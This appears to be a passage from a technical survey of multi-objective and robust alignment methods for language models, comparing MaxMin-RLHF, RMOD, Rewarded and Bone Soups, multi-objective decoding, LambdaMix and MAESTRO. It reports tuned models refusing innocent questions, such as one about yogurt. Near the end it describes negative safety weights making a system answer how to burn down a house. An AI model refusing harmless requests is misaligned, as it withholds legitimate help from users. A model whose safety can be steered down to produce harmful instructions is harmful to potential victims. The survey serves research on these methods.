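Tuning on lopsided data made the model worse for the minority than leaving it untuned. The problem came from the reward model. In the one pair for which the paper reports its accuracy, the reward model trained at 10:1 predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's. MaxMin-RLHF helped the minority without visibly hurting the majority.

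But MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned its reward models from evenly split data, so it should be compared with the single reward model trained at 1:1. It leads that model by 4.3 points for the second group and 1.4 for the first. A win rate on 50 prompts has a standard error of about 7 points, so leads this small could easily be chance. If they are real, the gain for both groups suggests that cleaner reward models are part of the cause, because protecting one group at the other's expense would help only that group.

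### RMOD finds the worst weights while it writes

Robust multi-objective decoding (RMOD) is applied while a language model generates a response and leaves the model itself unchanged. Son, Bankes and colleagues introduced it in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (March 2025, revised February 2026). The method needs a value function for each objective, which is a small network that predicts a response's final score on that objective from an unfinished version. Son and colleagues trained these networks on responses sampled from the unchanged model.

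The model writes in blocks of, say, 16 tokens. For each block z, RMOD sets up a game between the model and an adversary:

max over π of min over w of [ λ Σ_g w_g V_g(π) − KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

V_g(π) is the predicted score on objective g if π writes the next block and the unchanged model finishes the response. λ plays the role of 1/β. Because the expression is concave in π and linear in w, the order of the two players doesn't matter, and the weights can come first. For fixed weights, the best π is the familiar closed-form optimum. Substituting it leaves a problem in the weights alone:

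min over w of log E_ref[ exp(λ Σ_g w_g V_g(z)) ]

This logarithm is the highest penalised score any model can reach under the weights w. The adversary therefore picks the weights under which the matched model scores lowest. The problem is convex, with only one unknown per objective, so a computer can solve it quickly. At the solution, all objectives with nonzero weight have the same expected score, and those with zero weight score at least as high. If the three answers from the tuning example were the possible blocks and λ were 4, the worst weights would be 0.488 on helpfulness and 0.512 on truthfulness, and both objectives would average 0.632.

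There are far too many possible blocks to check, so RMOD works with a sample:

1. The language model writes K candidate blocks, usually 16.
2. The value functions score every candidate on every objective.
3. A short iterative calculation estimates the worst weights from those scores.
4. The program keeps the candidate with the highest weighted score and starts on the next block.

The published calculation only roughly solves the convex problem. It weights each candidate block by its probability under the reference model, even though the blocks were already sampled from that model, so likely blocks count twice. It also multiplies each objective's update by that objective's current weight. If the scores are positive and the weights are rescaled to sum to one, the calculation settles where weight times score is equal across objectives, whereas the true solution equalises the scores themselves.

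Keeping a single candidate is a further approximation. Suppose three blocks score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two objectives. The worst-case weights are equal, so the two lopsided blocks each get a weighted score of 0.5, higher than the balanced block's 0.45. Choosing at random between the lopsided blocks averages 0.5 on each objective, but whichever block is kept scores zero on one of them. RMOD can still make up for this in later blocks because it recalculates the weights for each block.

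### What RMOD adds to equal weights

Son and colleagues tested RMOD on prompts from HH-RLHF with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. GPT-4o scored each response separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. A response won if the lower of its two scores beat the lower score of the unchanged model's response.

| Method | Worst-case win rate, % | Seconds per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMOD | 59.1 | 3.28 |
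| Model trained to imitate RMOD's responses | 57.9 | 0.32 |
| Blockwise choice with equal weights | 57.6 | 3.14 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) with equal weights | 54.6 | 0.32 |
| DPO with equal weights | 52.8 | 0.32 |

RMOD scored 1.5 points higher than equal weights, a difference of about one standard error for 1,024 prompts. Finding the worst-case weights adds only 4.5% to the running time, because nearly all of that time is spent generating and scoring 16 candidates. Generating and scoring the candidates makes both blockwise methods about ten times slower than ordinary generation. Training a model on 16,000 of RMOD's responses removes the delay and keeps most of the gain.

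The lead over DPO is little evidence of robustness, since the DPO model had barely moved from the reference model (a KL divergence of about 0.6, compared with 8.5 for the model that imitates RMOD). A bigger problem for RMOD is that picking the most helpful of 16 complete answers, ignoring harmlessness, won 58.5% of comparisons, almost as many as RMOD did. The Gemma model already avoids most harmful answers, so helpfulness was probably the lower score most of the time, and a method that pursued helpfulness alone could do well.

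The difference is larger when measured by the reward models used for decoding. The lower of the two average rewards was 1.27 with RMOD and 1.12 with equal weights. On UltraFeedback prompts with safety as a fifth objective, equal weights traded safety for gains on the other four, while RMOD raised safety. This is the clearest case of a benefit from protecting the worst-served objective, and in this case that objective conflicts with the others.

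When Son and colleagues removed the safety objective, RMOD scored higher than equal weighting on all four remaining objectives, and therefore on their equal-weight average, which equal weighting was meant to maximise. A change of emphasis can't explain this, but errors in the value functions might, since a method that keeps changing its weights may depend less on any one faulty prediction.

The largest test used up to ten objectives, including autonomy, justice, compassion and the right to property. The model wrote a one-sentence comment on an everyday situation, and a separate model scored how strongly the comment supported each value. RMOD had a higher worst-case reward than equal weights throughout, but both declined as the number of objectives grew. Some decline is expected, because adding an objective can lower the minimum for a given set of responses but can't raise it. The worst-case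 reward also depended on which values were included. When Son and colleagues added the objectives in reverse order, it was already lower with two objectives.

RMOD protects the lowest score within each response. This is stricter than protecting the lowest average over a whole dataset, as group-robust preference optimization and MaxMin-RLHF do. A user who sends many prompts may not mind if one answer lacks detail and the next is slightly less safe than it could be, as long as neither detail nor safety suffers overall.

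### Changing the units changes the answer

Every worst-case method has to compare scores on different objectives to decide which is lowest, so the result depends on the units. The three answers from before have helpfulness and truthfulness scores of A (1.0, 0.2), B (0.7, 0.7) and C (0.1, 1.0). If we ignore the penalty for moving away from the reference model, the best worst-case choice is to give B every time, which guarantees a score of 0.7 on both objectives.

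Suppose all the truthfulness scores are halved, as might happen if someone recorded marks out of 10 as marks out of 20. The answers then score (1.0, 0.1), (0.7, 0.35) and (0.1, 0.5). The best worst-case choice becomes a blend that gives B about 53% of the time and C about 47%, with both averages at 0.42. In the original units, this blend has a truthfulness of 0.84 and a helpfulness of only 0.42. Nobody's preferences have changed, but the model is much less helpful because the new scale makes truthfulness look like the worse-served objective.

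A worst-case method also depends on each objective's zero point, because adding a constant to every score on one objective can change which objective is lowest. In tuning with fixed weights, the added constant has no effect, and changing an objective's unit is the same as changing its weight. The dependence on zero points is a particular problem for reward models learned from comparisons, because their zero points are arbitrary. The printed algorithm for MaxMin-RLHF nevertheless compares the groups' raw average rewards.

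Son and colleagues deal with this on UltraFeedback by standardising each objective's scores, subtracting their average over the training responses and dividing by their standard deviation. In the three-answer example, standardising over the untuned model's answers leads to about 97% B and 3% C, whichever unit truthfulness was originally measured in. But the result then depends on the untuned model. If nearly all its responses are coherent, the standard deviation of coherence is tiny, so a trivial lapse gets a very low standardised score.

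Minimising the largest regret removes the problem of the zero point, because constants cancel when one score is subtracted from another. It doesn't remove the problem of units. With the original scores, the choice is again B. If truthfulness is mistakenly recorded at half its value, the choice becomes 73% B and 27% A, because losses of truthfulness now look half as large. This method then protects truthfulness too little, whereas maximising the lowest score protects it too much.

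DPO losses share a common unit, which Vári-Kakas and colleagues count as an advantage, but the differing minimum losses remain a problem. Subtracting the lowest loss that each group's labels allow would help, but the developer would have to estimate it. Win rates against the untuned model also share one scale, but they ignore how much better or worse an answer is.

None of these remedies determines how much helpfulness is worth a given amount of truthfulness. Worst-case training still requires the developer to make that value judgment, by setting the units for each objective instead of the weights. The choice can be easier where a natural minimum standard exists, such as a limit on the rate of dangerous answers that everyone would insist on.

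### What the average user gives up

Suppose 80% of users weight helpfulness at 0.9 and truthfulness at 0.1, and the other 20% have the reverse weights. A model that always gives A scores 0.92 for the majority and 0.28 for the minority, an average of 0.79 across all users. A model that always gives B scores 0.70 for everyone. Protecting the minority by choosing B over A therefore lowers the average score by 0.09 and raises the minority's score by 0.42.

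Whether that is a good exchange depends on what the scores mean. It probably is if the minority consists of patients who act on false medical advice, but probably not if it consists of people who find the model's tone slightly too chatty. As a developer names more objectives, the worst-served one is more likely to be something that few users care about or that no response can do well.

The parameter χ doesn't always offer a smooth compromise. Under the softer rule, with the groups' actual shares as the fixed weights, the best model for the scores here always gives A if χ is below 0.18 and always B if it is above. A penalty for moving away from the reference model would make the change gradual, but a small error in χ could still matter a lot.

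### RACO and MGDA-Decoupled reduce conflict during training

Two methods from 2026, RACO and MGDA-Decoupled, address a different source of loss. When objectives pull the model's parameters in opposing directions, a training step that lowers the weighted loss can raise the loss on one objective. Both methods look for steps that avoid this and, like COVER, adjust the balance between objectives during training.

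*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACO. The user supplies the weights, and each objective has its own preference pairs and DPO loss. At every step, RACO computes the weighted gradient, then looks for a correction, within a fixed distance of that gradient, that most helps whichever objective would improve least. In large models the correction can favour a low-weight objective too much, so RACO caps each objective's share in the correction at the user's weight for that objective. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, correction shares of 0.3 and 0.7 become 0.3 and 0.2.

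Chen and colleagues tuned models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to write summaries that are both good and short. The two objectives favoured opposite summaries in 60% of the 92,858 training pairs. When the weights were unequal, ordinary weighted training generally improved the objective with more weight and made the other worse, while RACO improved both. RACO also reached the best set of trade-offs across five weightings. Its results on BeaverTails were less uniform. With a judge that put harmlessness first, its win rate was 43% in one comparison and 79% in another.

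MGDA-Decoupled, from Vári-Kakas and colleagues, computes the objectives' weights instead of taking them from the user. It divides each objective's gradient by that objective's current loss, finds the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible, and then applies those weights to the original gradients. An objective with a high loss and a small gradient gets more weight, on the assumption that it has more room to improve. As in group weighting, that assumption can fail when noisy labels keep a loss high.

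On UltraFeedback, MGDA-Decoupled beat equal weights on all four objectives with both models, but its lead in wins minus losses was only 0.3 to 1.4 points. Its overall gain over the untuned model was 2.3 points for Gemma and 4.7 for Qwen. Vári-Kakas and colleagues expect larger gains where objectives conflict more.

Moving a model closer to the Pareto front is different from choosing a point on it. A method that moves the model closer can raise its score under many mixtures, including unfamiliar ones, because it recovers performance that poor training lost. But it doesn't prepare the model for new weights. Chen and colleagues prove that any point RACO's training converges to is a critical point of the user's weighted loss, the same kind of point that ordinary training seeks. MGDA-Decoupled stops at a trade-off that depends on the path of training, not on how people will later weigh the objectives.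 Even perfect optimisation doesn't prevent the drop in performance when the weights shift, since the tuned models in the three-answer example were already exact optima for their weights.

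## What if the user can state the weights when using the model?

A developer doesn't need to hedge against different mixtures if the user will state the weights. The simplest approach is to tune a separate model for each mixture on a grid and load the one closest to the user's request. Each is the matched model for its own weights, so regret comes only from rounding the request. But the number of training runs grows quickly with the number of objectives. With weights in steps of 0.1, two objectives need 11 models, three need 66 and four need 286.

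Steerable models offer a similar choice at lower cost. The user's weights enter at the time of use, through the network's parameters, its output probabilities or its prompt. (Engineers often call the parameters "weights" too, but here the word always means mixture weights.)

### Averaging the parameters

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, start from the fact that developers usually don't know the user's real reward during training. If they fix one mixture anyway, the engineers end up deciding the trade-off for everyone. Rame and colleagues instead tune one model per objective, all from the same starting model, and settle the trade-off afterwards by averaging the parameters:

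θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + … + w_Kθ_K

A network's output isn't a linear function of its parameters, so the average of two good networks can be useless. The method depends on linear mode connectivity, which means that on every objective the averaged model scores at least as high as the weighted average of the separate models' scores. If two models score 0.8 and 0.4 for helpfulness, a model that averages them equally must score at least 0.6. In the experiments, this held for models that shared a pretrained starting point and had stayed close to it, but it doesn't hold for networks trained from scratch. Rame and colleagues have a proof only for a simplified case, in which each reward falls off quadratically from its peak.

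The condition is also weaker than it sounds, because a system that picked one of the two models at random for each prompt would meet it exactly. Rame and colleagues therefore need a second assumption, that the averaged models lie on the Pareto front. They tested this on summaries written by a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, comparing averages of two models with models trained separately on each mixture. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so smaller is better. Averaging needed only two training runs and did about as well as separate training, which needed one for each mixture. The areas were 0.367 for averaging and 0.340 for separate training on news articles, and 1.176 and 1.186 on Reddit posts.

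### Bone Soups trains on skewed mixtures

Plain averaging can miss the best compromise even in the quadratic case. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example with two parameters, x and y:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The first reward peaks at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1). Under equal weights, the average of the peaks, (2, 0), scores −3.50, while the best point, (2, −0.6), scores −2.60. The best point is closer to the second peak in y because the second reward is four times as sensitive to y as the first, which a plain average doesn't take into account.

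Xie and colleagues instead train each model on a mixture that favours one objective without excluding the other. With training weights of 0.6 and 0.4 in one run and 0.4 and 0.6 in the other, the two optima average to (2, −0.58), and the score is −2.60 to two decimals.

The user's weights then no longer serve directly as averaging coefficients. For two objectives, if the favoured objective has a weight of b in each run, the first model's coefficient for a requested weight w is

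(w − 1 + b)/(2b − 1)

With b = 0.6 and w = 0.9, the coefficient is 2.5, so the system takes 2.5 times the first model's parameters and subtracts 1.5 times the second's. This is extrapolation, and it works less well than interpolation. In the quadratic example, the regret at w = 0.9 is 0.26, versus 0.22 for plain averaging. At w = 1 it is 0.87, versus zero for plain averaging. Skewed training helps when the requested weights are balanced but can hurt when they are extreme.

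In Xie and colleagues' tests on Llama-2 7B, Bone Soups did better overall than Rewarded Soups. They measured hypervolume, the area that a method's trade-offs cover relative to a fixed reference point, so larger is better. For helpfulness and harmlessness, Bone Soups reached 1.24 and Rewarded Soups 1.06. Some of this lead may come from an extra step that moves the averaged model away from the reference model by a tuned amount.

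The choice of b also matters. Xie and colleagues try 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for a fifth of the training steps and keep the best. In a later comparison, *Which Preferences to Train On?* found that the front collapsed for some values, especially 0.6, which has the most extreme extrapolation.

### Combining the output probabilities

In multi-objective decoding, the separately tuned models stay separate, and the program combines their predictions for each next token. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, raise each model's probability to the power of its weight and multiply the results. The rule follows from the closed-form optimum. If π_k is the model tuned on objective k alone, then

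π₁^w₁ · … · π_K^w_K ∝ π_ref · exp((w₁r₁ + … + w_Kr_K)/β)

The right-hand side is the matched model for the weights w. For whole responses and perfectly tuned models, the combination therefore has no regret at any weights, including weights nobody trained on.

The three answers from earlier show how much it matters how the tuned models are combined. With β = 0.25, tuning on helpfulness alone gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.75, 0.23 and 0.02. Tuning on truthfulness alone gives 0.03, 0.22 and 0.75. Multiplying the square roots of the two probabilities for each answer and rescaling gives 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25, the same as tuning at equal weights. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 0.39, 0.23 and 0.38. The averaged model gives the compromise answer B about half as often, and it scores 0.603 under equal weights, below the untuned model's 0.617.

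Real systems only approximate the formula because they can't multiply the models' probabilities for every possible response. They combine them one token at a time, and a token that all the models rate highly may lead to a sentence that only one of them would finish well. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and also bound the loss from imperfect tuning. If each model's log-probabilities are within L of the ideal ones, and both the actual and the ideal models are within C of the reference model, the loss is at most 2e^C · L. At C = 5 the multiplier is about 300, so the bound is useful only for lightly tuned models.

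Parameter averaging has no comparable guarantee. Shi and colleagues prove that, with the usual KL penalty, in some cases no average of the models' parameters gives the best model. Averaging can fail in an attention layer, for example, if two models differ only in the signs of two matrices that the layer multiplies together. Flipping both signs leaves the layer's output unchanged, but averaging the flipped matrices with the originals gives zero. Models that share a starting point are unlikely to differ in this way, so the theorem doesn't show that averaging fails often.

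In their tests, multi-objective decoding with three Llama-2 7B models at equal weights gave 12.8% more total reward than averaging the models' parameters. Xie and colleagues found the two methods nearly equal, with hypervolumes of 1.08 and 1.06 for helpfulness and harmlessness, and 1.09 and 1.12 for helpfulness and humor. Multi-objective decoding has to run every model for every token, but it can combine models of different sizes if they split text into the same tokens.

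### One model that takes the weights as input

The remaining methods train a single model to respond to the weights. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) builds on ordinary supervised fine-tuning by putting target scores in the prompt. Reward models first score every response in the training data. The method then adds these scores to the prompts and trains the model to produce responses with those scores. In a second stage, the model writes new responses to ambitious targets, and the method keeps those that score well on at least one objective for further training.

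When the model is used, a formula turns the user's weights into target scores. If an objective's weight is at least 1/K, where K is the number of objectives, its target is the highest score seen in training. Below that, the target falls in proportion to the weight. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the first target is the maximum and the second is 40% of the way from the minimum to the maximum. With equal weights, both targets in the prompt are the maximum, which may be impossible to achieve together. The model is trained to imitate responses with given scores, not to maximise the weighted sum.

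MO-ODPO, from *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), puts the weights in the prompt. For each prompt, the program draws random weights, samples two responses, and labels the one with the higher weighted score as preferred. DPO then trains on the pair. The weights affect only the labels of pairs on which the objectives disagree, so the method has little to learn from if the starting model rarely produces such pairs. *Which Preferences to Train On?* reports this problem in a reimplementation of MO-ODPO on Llama-2 7B, where the model behaved almost the same at every setting of the weights. The original work used a larger model and updated all its parameters.

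Other methods use the user's weights to set some of the network's parameters. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Language Policy*, train several copies of some parameters together and blend the copies according to the weights. On two summarization datasets, their models gave better trade-offs than earlier methods. Wang and colleagues also found that models given the weights in the prompt are sensitive to which weights are used in training. Panacea, a 2024 method by Zhong and colleagues, uses a low-rank adapter, a small set of trainable matrices added to a frozen network. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), Panacea inserts the weights into the adapter as singular values, which set how strongly each component acts.

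*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) tests the newest of these methods, LambdaMix, on models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. LambdaMix has one adapter per objective and blends the adapters in proportion to the objectives' weights, as Rewarded Soups does with whole models. Unlike Rewarded Soups, it trains the components together. At each step it draws a set of weights, generates responses with the adapters blended in those proportions, and uses the same weights to combine the rewards. The adapters therefore get feedback on the responses they produce jointly.

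| Method | Training runs for K objectives | What runs for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| One model per mixture | One per mixture | One model |
| Rewarded Soups, Bone Soups | K | One averaged model |
| Multi-objective decoding | K | All K models |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1, in several stages | One model, targets in the prompt |
| MO-ODPO | 1 | One model, weights in the prompt |
| Conditional Language Policy, Panacea, LambdaMix | 1 | One model with extra parameters |

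### MAESTRO

A model that takes weights as input must be trained on some selection of them, and until recently developers fixed that selection before training. Minjae Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Sangdon Park show in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that this choice can determine whether the method works. They draw the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over non-negative numbers that sum to one, with one parameter α per objective. For two objectives, α = (1, 1) makes all weightings equally likely, (5, 5) favours balanced ones and (0.5, 0.5) favours extreme ones.

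Training on balanced weights was the best of the three fixed choices for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the worst for humor and helpfulness. In the latter case, the model gave nearly the same trade-off whatever weights the user stated in the prompt, and training on extreme weights restored the range of trade-offs.

Lee and colleagues attribute this to regions of the weight space that are hard for a particular pair of objectives. A region may be hard because the preferred response changes at a weight that training samples rarely exceed. In the antibiotic example, it changes at a helpfulness weight of 0.6, so training on balanced weights includes cases where each answer wins. If it changed at 0.9, the answer preferred above that weight would almost never win in the same training. A weight above 0.9 comes up about once in 1,100 draws under α = (5, 5), compared with one draw in five under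 (0.5, 0.5).

MAESTRO, their method, adjusts the distribution during training. The prompt states the weights in words, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", along with a short description of each objective. Each round then has two steps:

1. An adversary draws eight sets of weights, has the current model answer a prompt under each, scores the answers and updates α.
2. The program draws weights from the updated distribution for 64 prompts and trains the model on the weighted reward with PPO.

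The adversary's update is

α_i ← α_i · exp(−η g_i), where g_i = average of (R − b)(log w_i − E[log w_i])

R is an answer's weighted score, b is the average score of the eight answers, and η is a step size of 0.1 for two objectives. If answers score below average when objective i has an unusually high weight, g_i is negative and α_i rises, so high weights on i become more common. Suppose α is (1, 1) and only two weight vectors are drawn, (0.9, 0.1) with a score of 0.3 and (0.1, 0.9) with a score of 0.7. Then α becomes about (1.02, 0.98), and the average weight on the first objective rises from 0.50 to 0.51. If answers score badly under balanced weights, both parameters rise and later draws cluster around the middle.

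Different reward models use different scales, so the adversary replaces each raw score with a smoothed rank among the eight answers. The language model still trains on the raw weighted rewards.

### What MAESTRO achieved

Lee and colleagues trained every method from Llama-2 7B and repeated the main runs with five random seeds. The table gives the average score under the requested weights across 11 settings. This is their most relevant measure here because it is based on the mixture the user asked for. The first two score columns use BeaverTails and the third uses Reddit summaries. The training costs are for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails.

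| Method | Harmless–helpful | Humor–helpful | Summary quality–faithfulness | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 18.53 |
| Bone Soups | 1.12 | 1.23 | 0.65 | at least 18.78 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 20.12 |
| Panacea | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 20.37 |
| MAESTRO | 1.32 | 1.51 | 0.60 | 8.95 |

On BeaverTails, MAESTRO's lead is several times the variation between seeds. MAESTRO also produced the best Pareto front on HH-RLHF, and it outperformed Bone Soups at three learning rates. It ranked third on summarization, where the two objectives hardly conflict.

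MAESTRO saves compute because it takes about as many GPU hours as one ordinary tuning run. Tuning eleven separate models took 101.94 GPU hours, or 9.27 each, and the two models for Rewarded Soups also took 9.27 each. The saving over averaging methods should grow with the number of objectives.

MAESTRO matched or beat the separately tuned models, which are meant to be the best possible for their weights. Steering alone can't explain why it would beat them. Either the shared model trained more effectively or it moved further from the reference model. Lee and colleagues note that the same penalty can affect a shared model more or less strongly than separate ones.

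They also rescored the BeaverTails and HH-RLHF answers with reward models that none of the methods had trained on. MAESTRO stayed ahead, while Rewards-in-Context fell far behind, which suggests that it had overfitted to its original reward models. The rescoring also showed that the HH-RLHF harmlessness scores were flawed. At high harmlessness weights, the models refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, and the training reward model gave higher scores to those refusals.

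### Does the adversary find badly served weights?

Lee and colleagues describe the adversary as moving toward the weights where the model performs worst. But a low score can also mean that no model could do better at those weights. In the three-answer example, the matched models score 0.83 at (0.9, 0.1), 0.63 at equal weights and 0.82 at (0.1, 0.9). All three have zero regret, yet an adversary that minimises the score would choose equal weights. When objectives conflict, the best attainable score is generally lower at intermediate weights, because a compromise answer is rarely as good on either objective as an answer specialised for it.

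Replacing scores with ranks solves only part of this problem. An objective no longer seems neglected just because every response scores low on it. But if the model follows its instructions well, answers written under extreme weights rank high on the objective with the most weight, and answers written under balanced weights rank near the middle on both. The adversary therefore still moves toward balanced weights.

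The opposite case, in which the model ignores the stated weights completely, is more troubling. The expected weighted rank is then exactly one half at every setting, so the adversary gets no signal to train on extreme weights, even though the model does badly there. Lee and colleagues saw this kind of collapse on humor and helpfulness when they trained only on balanced weights.

MAESTRO nevertheless matched or beat all three fixed distributions on both pairs of objectives. Lee and colleagues report that scores were far lower near the middle than at the extremes, and that the adversary therefore concentrated on the middle. If so, MAESTRO's good results may come from the order of training. It starts with all weights equally likely, so the model can learn to tell extreme requests apart before it practises on balanced ones. LambdaMix also gets good results with the reverse order, starting at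 equal weights and widening the range.

Two checks would help to settle the question. The first is a run that follows the same sequence of distributions without feedback from the model's scores, and the second compares the adversary's choices with regret. Lee and colleagues have most of what the second check needs because they trained matched models at 11 settings. They call the rank-based update a heuristic and don't claim that it follows the exact gradient of the worst-case objective.

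### Most users don't have weights to state

All these methods need somebody to supply the weights, and few people could say whether they want helpfulness weighted at 60% or 70%. Son and colleagues' RMOD needs no weights from the user, but only because it goes back to hedging against uncertainty about them.

Another option is to infer the user's priorities from examples. In *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024), the user compares a few pairs of responses, and a second network turns those choices into adjustments to the language model's parameters. The user never has to name an objective, but a few choices may be consistent with many different priorities.

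A third option is to predict suitable weights from the prompt. *Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a small extra network. Part of the network's training target comes from the model's own responses, with a higher weight for objectives on which the response scored higher. The obliging antibiotic answer, with 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for truthfulness, would produce a target weight of 0.65 for helpfulness at a temperature of 1. Weights learned this way partly reflect what the model already does well, and they are the same for a patient and a pharmacist who type the same prompt.

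### The response to a stated weight is uneven

Even in a perfect system, equal changes in a weight wouldn't have equal effects, though users may expect them to. In the antibiotic example with β = 0.02, raising the helpfulness weight from 0 to 0.5 leaves the obliging answer below 1% of responses, while raising it from 0.55 to 0.65 takes that answer from 8% to 92%. The units of the reward models also matter, as they do for worst-case methods, so "80% harmless" can mean different things in two systems.

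A fairer test is to measure whether each objective improves when its weight rises, and by how much in total. If two objectives' scores are negatively correlated across responses, the covariance law implies that, for an ideal model, raising an objective's weight never lowers its score. Karouzos and Aletras ran this test at 11 settings on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model tuned for helpfulness and harmlessness.

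| Measure | LambdaMix | Weights in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Range of average helpfulness | 1.93 | 0.30 |
| Range of average harmlessness | 1.98 | 0.38 |
| Steps where helpfulness moved the wrong way | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Steps where harmlessness moved the wrong way | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Stating the weights in the prompt had little effect here, which is hard to reconcile with MAESTRO's results. The studies used different models, reward models and training algorithms, and neither tested the other's method. It is therefore unclear whether prompts are a weak way to convey weights or only work with MAESTRO's kind of training.

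The way LambdaMix trains its adapters matters because a setting has a large effect only if the model has been trained to respond to it. When Karouzos and Aletras varied the blend of adapters but kept the reward weights equal, the range of helpfulness shrank to 0.12. When they varied only the reward weights, it was 0.14.

Control was better on a task that combined mathematics problems with formatting instructions. On the 27-billion-parameter model, raising the weight on correct answers increased accuracy from 47% to 95%, while compliance with the instructions fell from 98% to 75%. Neither score ever moved in the wrong direction. But when the task was to rewrite comments to hide personal details, five of the 11 settings gave identical scores on the same model.

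Averages can also hide erratic behaviour on single prompts. On a prompt about manipulation techniques in marketing, the 9-billion-parameter LambdaMix model scored 10.6 for harmlessness with all the weight on harmlessness, 5.8 with equal weights and 7.8 with all the weight on helpfulness.

### Objectives that nobody trained

Users of a steerable model can set weights only for the objectives the developer included. If those are helpfulness and harmlessness, a user who wants brevity has no setting for it. The developer can add brevity to Rewarded Soups or multi-objective decoding by training one more model, but adding it to Panacea or LambdaMix would usually require retraining the shared model.

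A user can at least name a new objective in the prompt. Lee and colleagues took a model that MAESTRO had trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and asked it to balance humor and helpfulness, changing only the text before the question. They also tried the reverse. With the same prompts, the trained models covered four to five times the range of the untuned model, which suggests that they had learned something general about following stated weights. But each test introduced only one new objective, and the starting model had already learned something about humor and harmlessness. An objective that is harder to describe in a sentence may transfer less well.

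### Turning safety down

When harmlessness is one of the settings, a user can lower it. Shi and colleagues demonstrate this with multi-objective decoding, which accepts negative weights. They combined a model tuned for helpfulness with one tuned for safety, neither of which was trained to be harmful. When they changed the weights from 1 on helpfulness and 0 on safety to 5 and −4, the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9, and the system enthusiastically answered a question about burning down a house.

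Karouzos and Aletras recommend testing the available settings for harmful outputs before release and restricting those settings where necessary. Rame and colleagues support personalisation only within limits, partly because a model that adapts fully to each user could reinforce that user's biases.

Such limits are easier to enforce when the weights act on parameters or output probabilities, because the developer's software can reject a forbidden value. When the weights are part of the prompt, a user might type a different instruction. As the marketing example shows, a minimum weight on harmlessness doesn't guarantee a minimum level of harmlessness. A developer who needs that guarantee has to check the model's responses directly.
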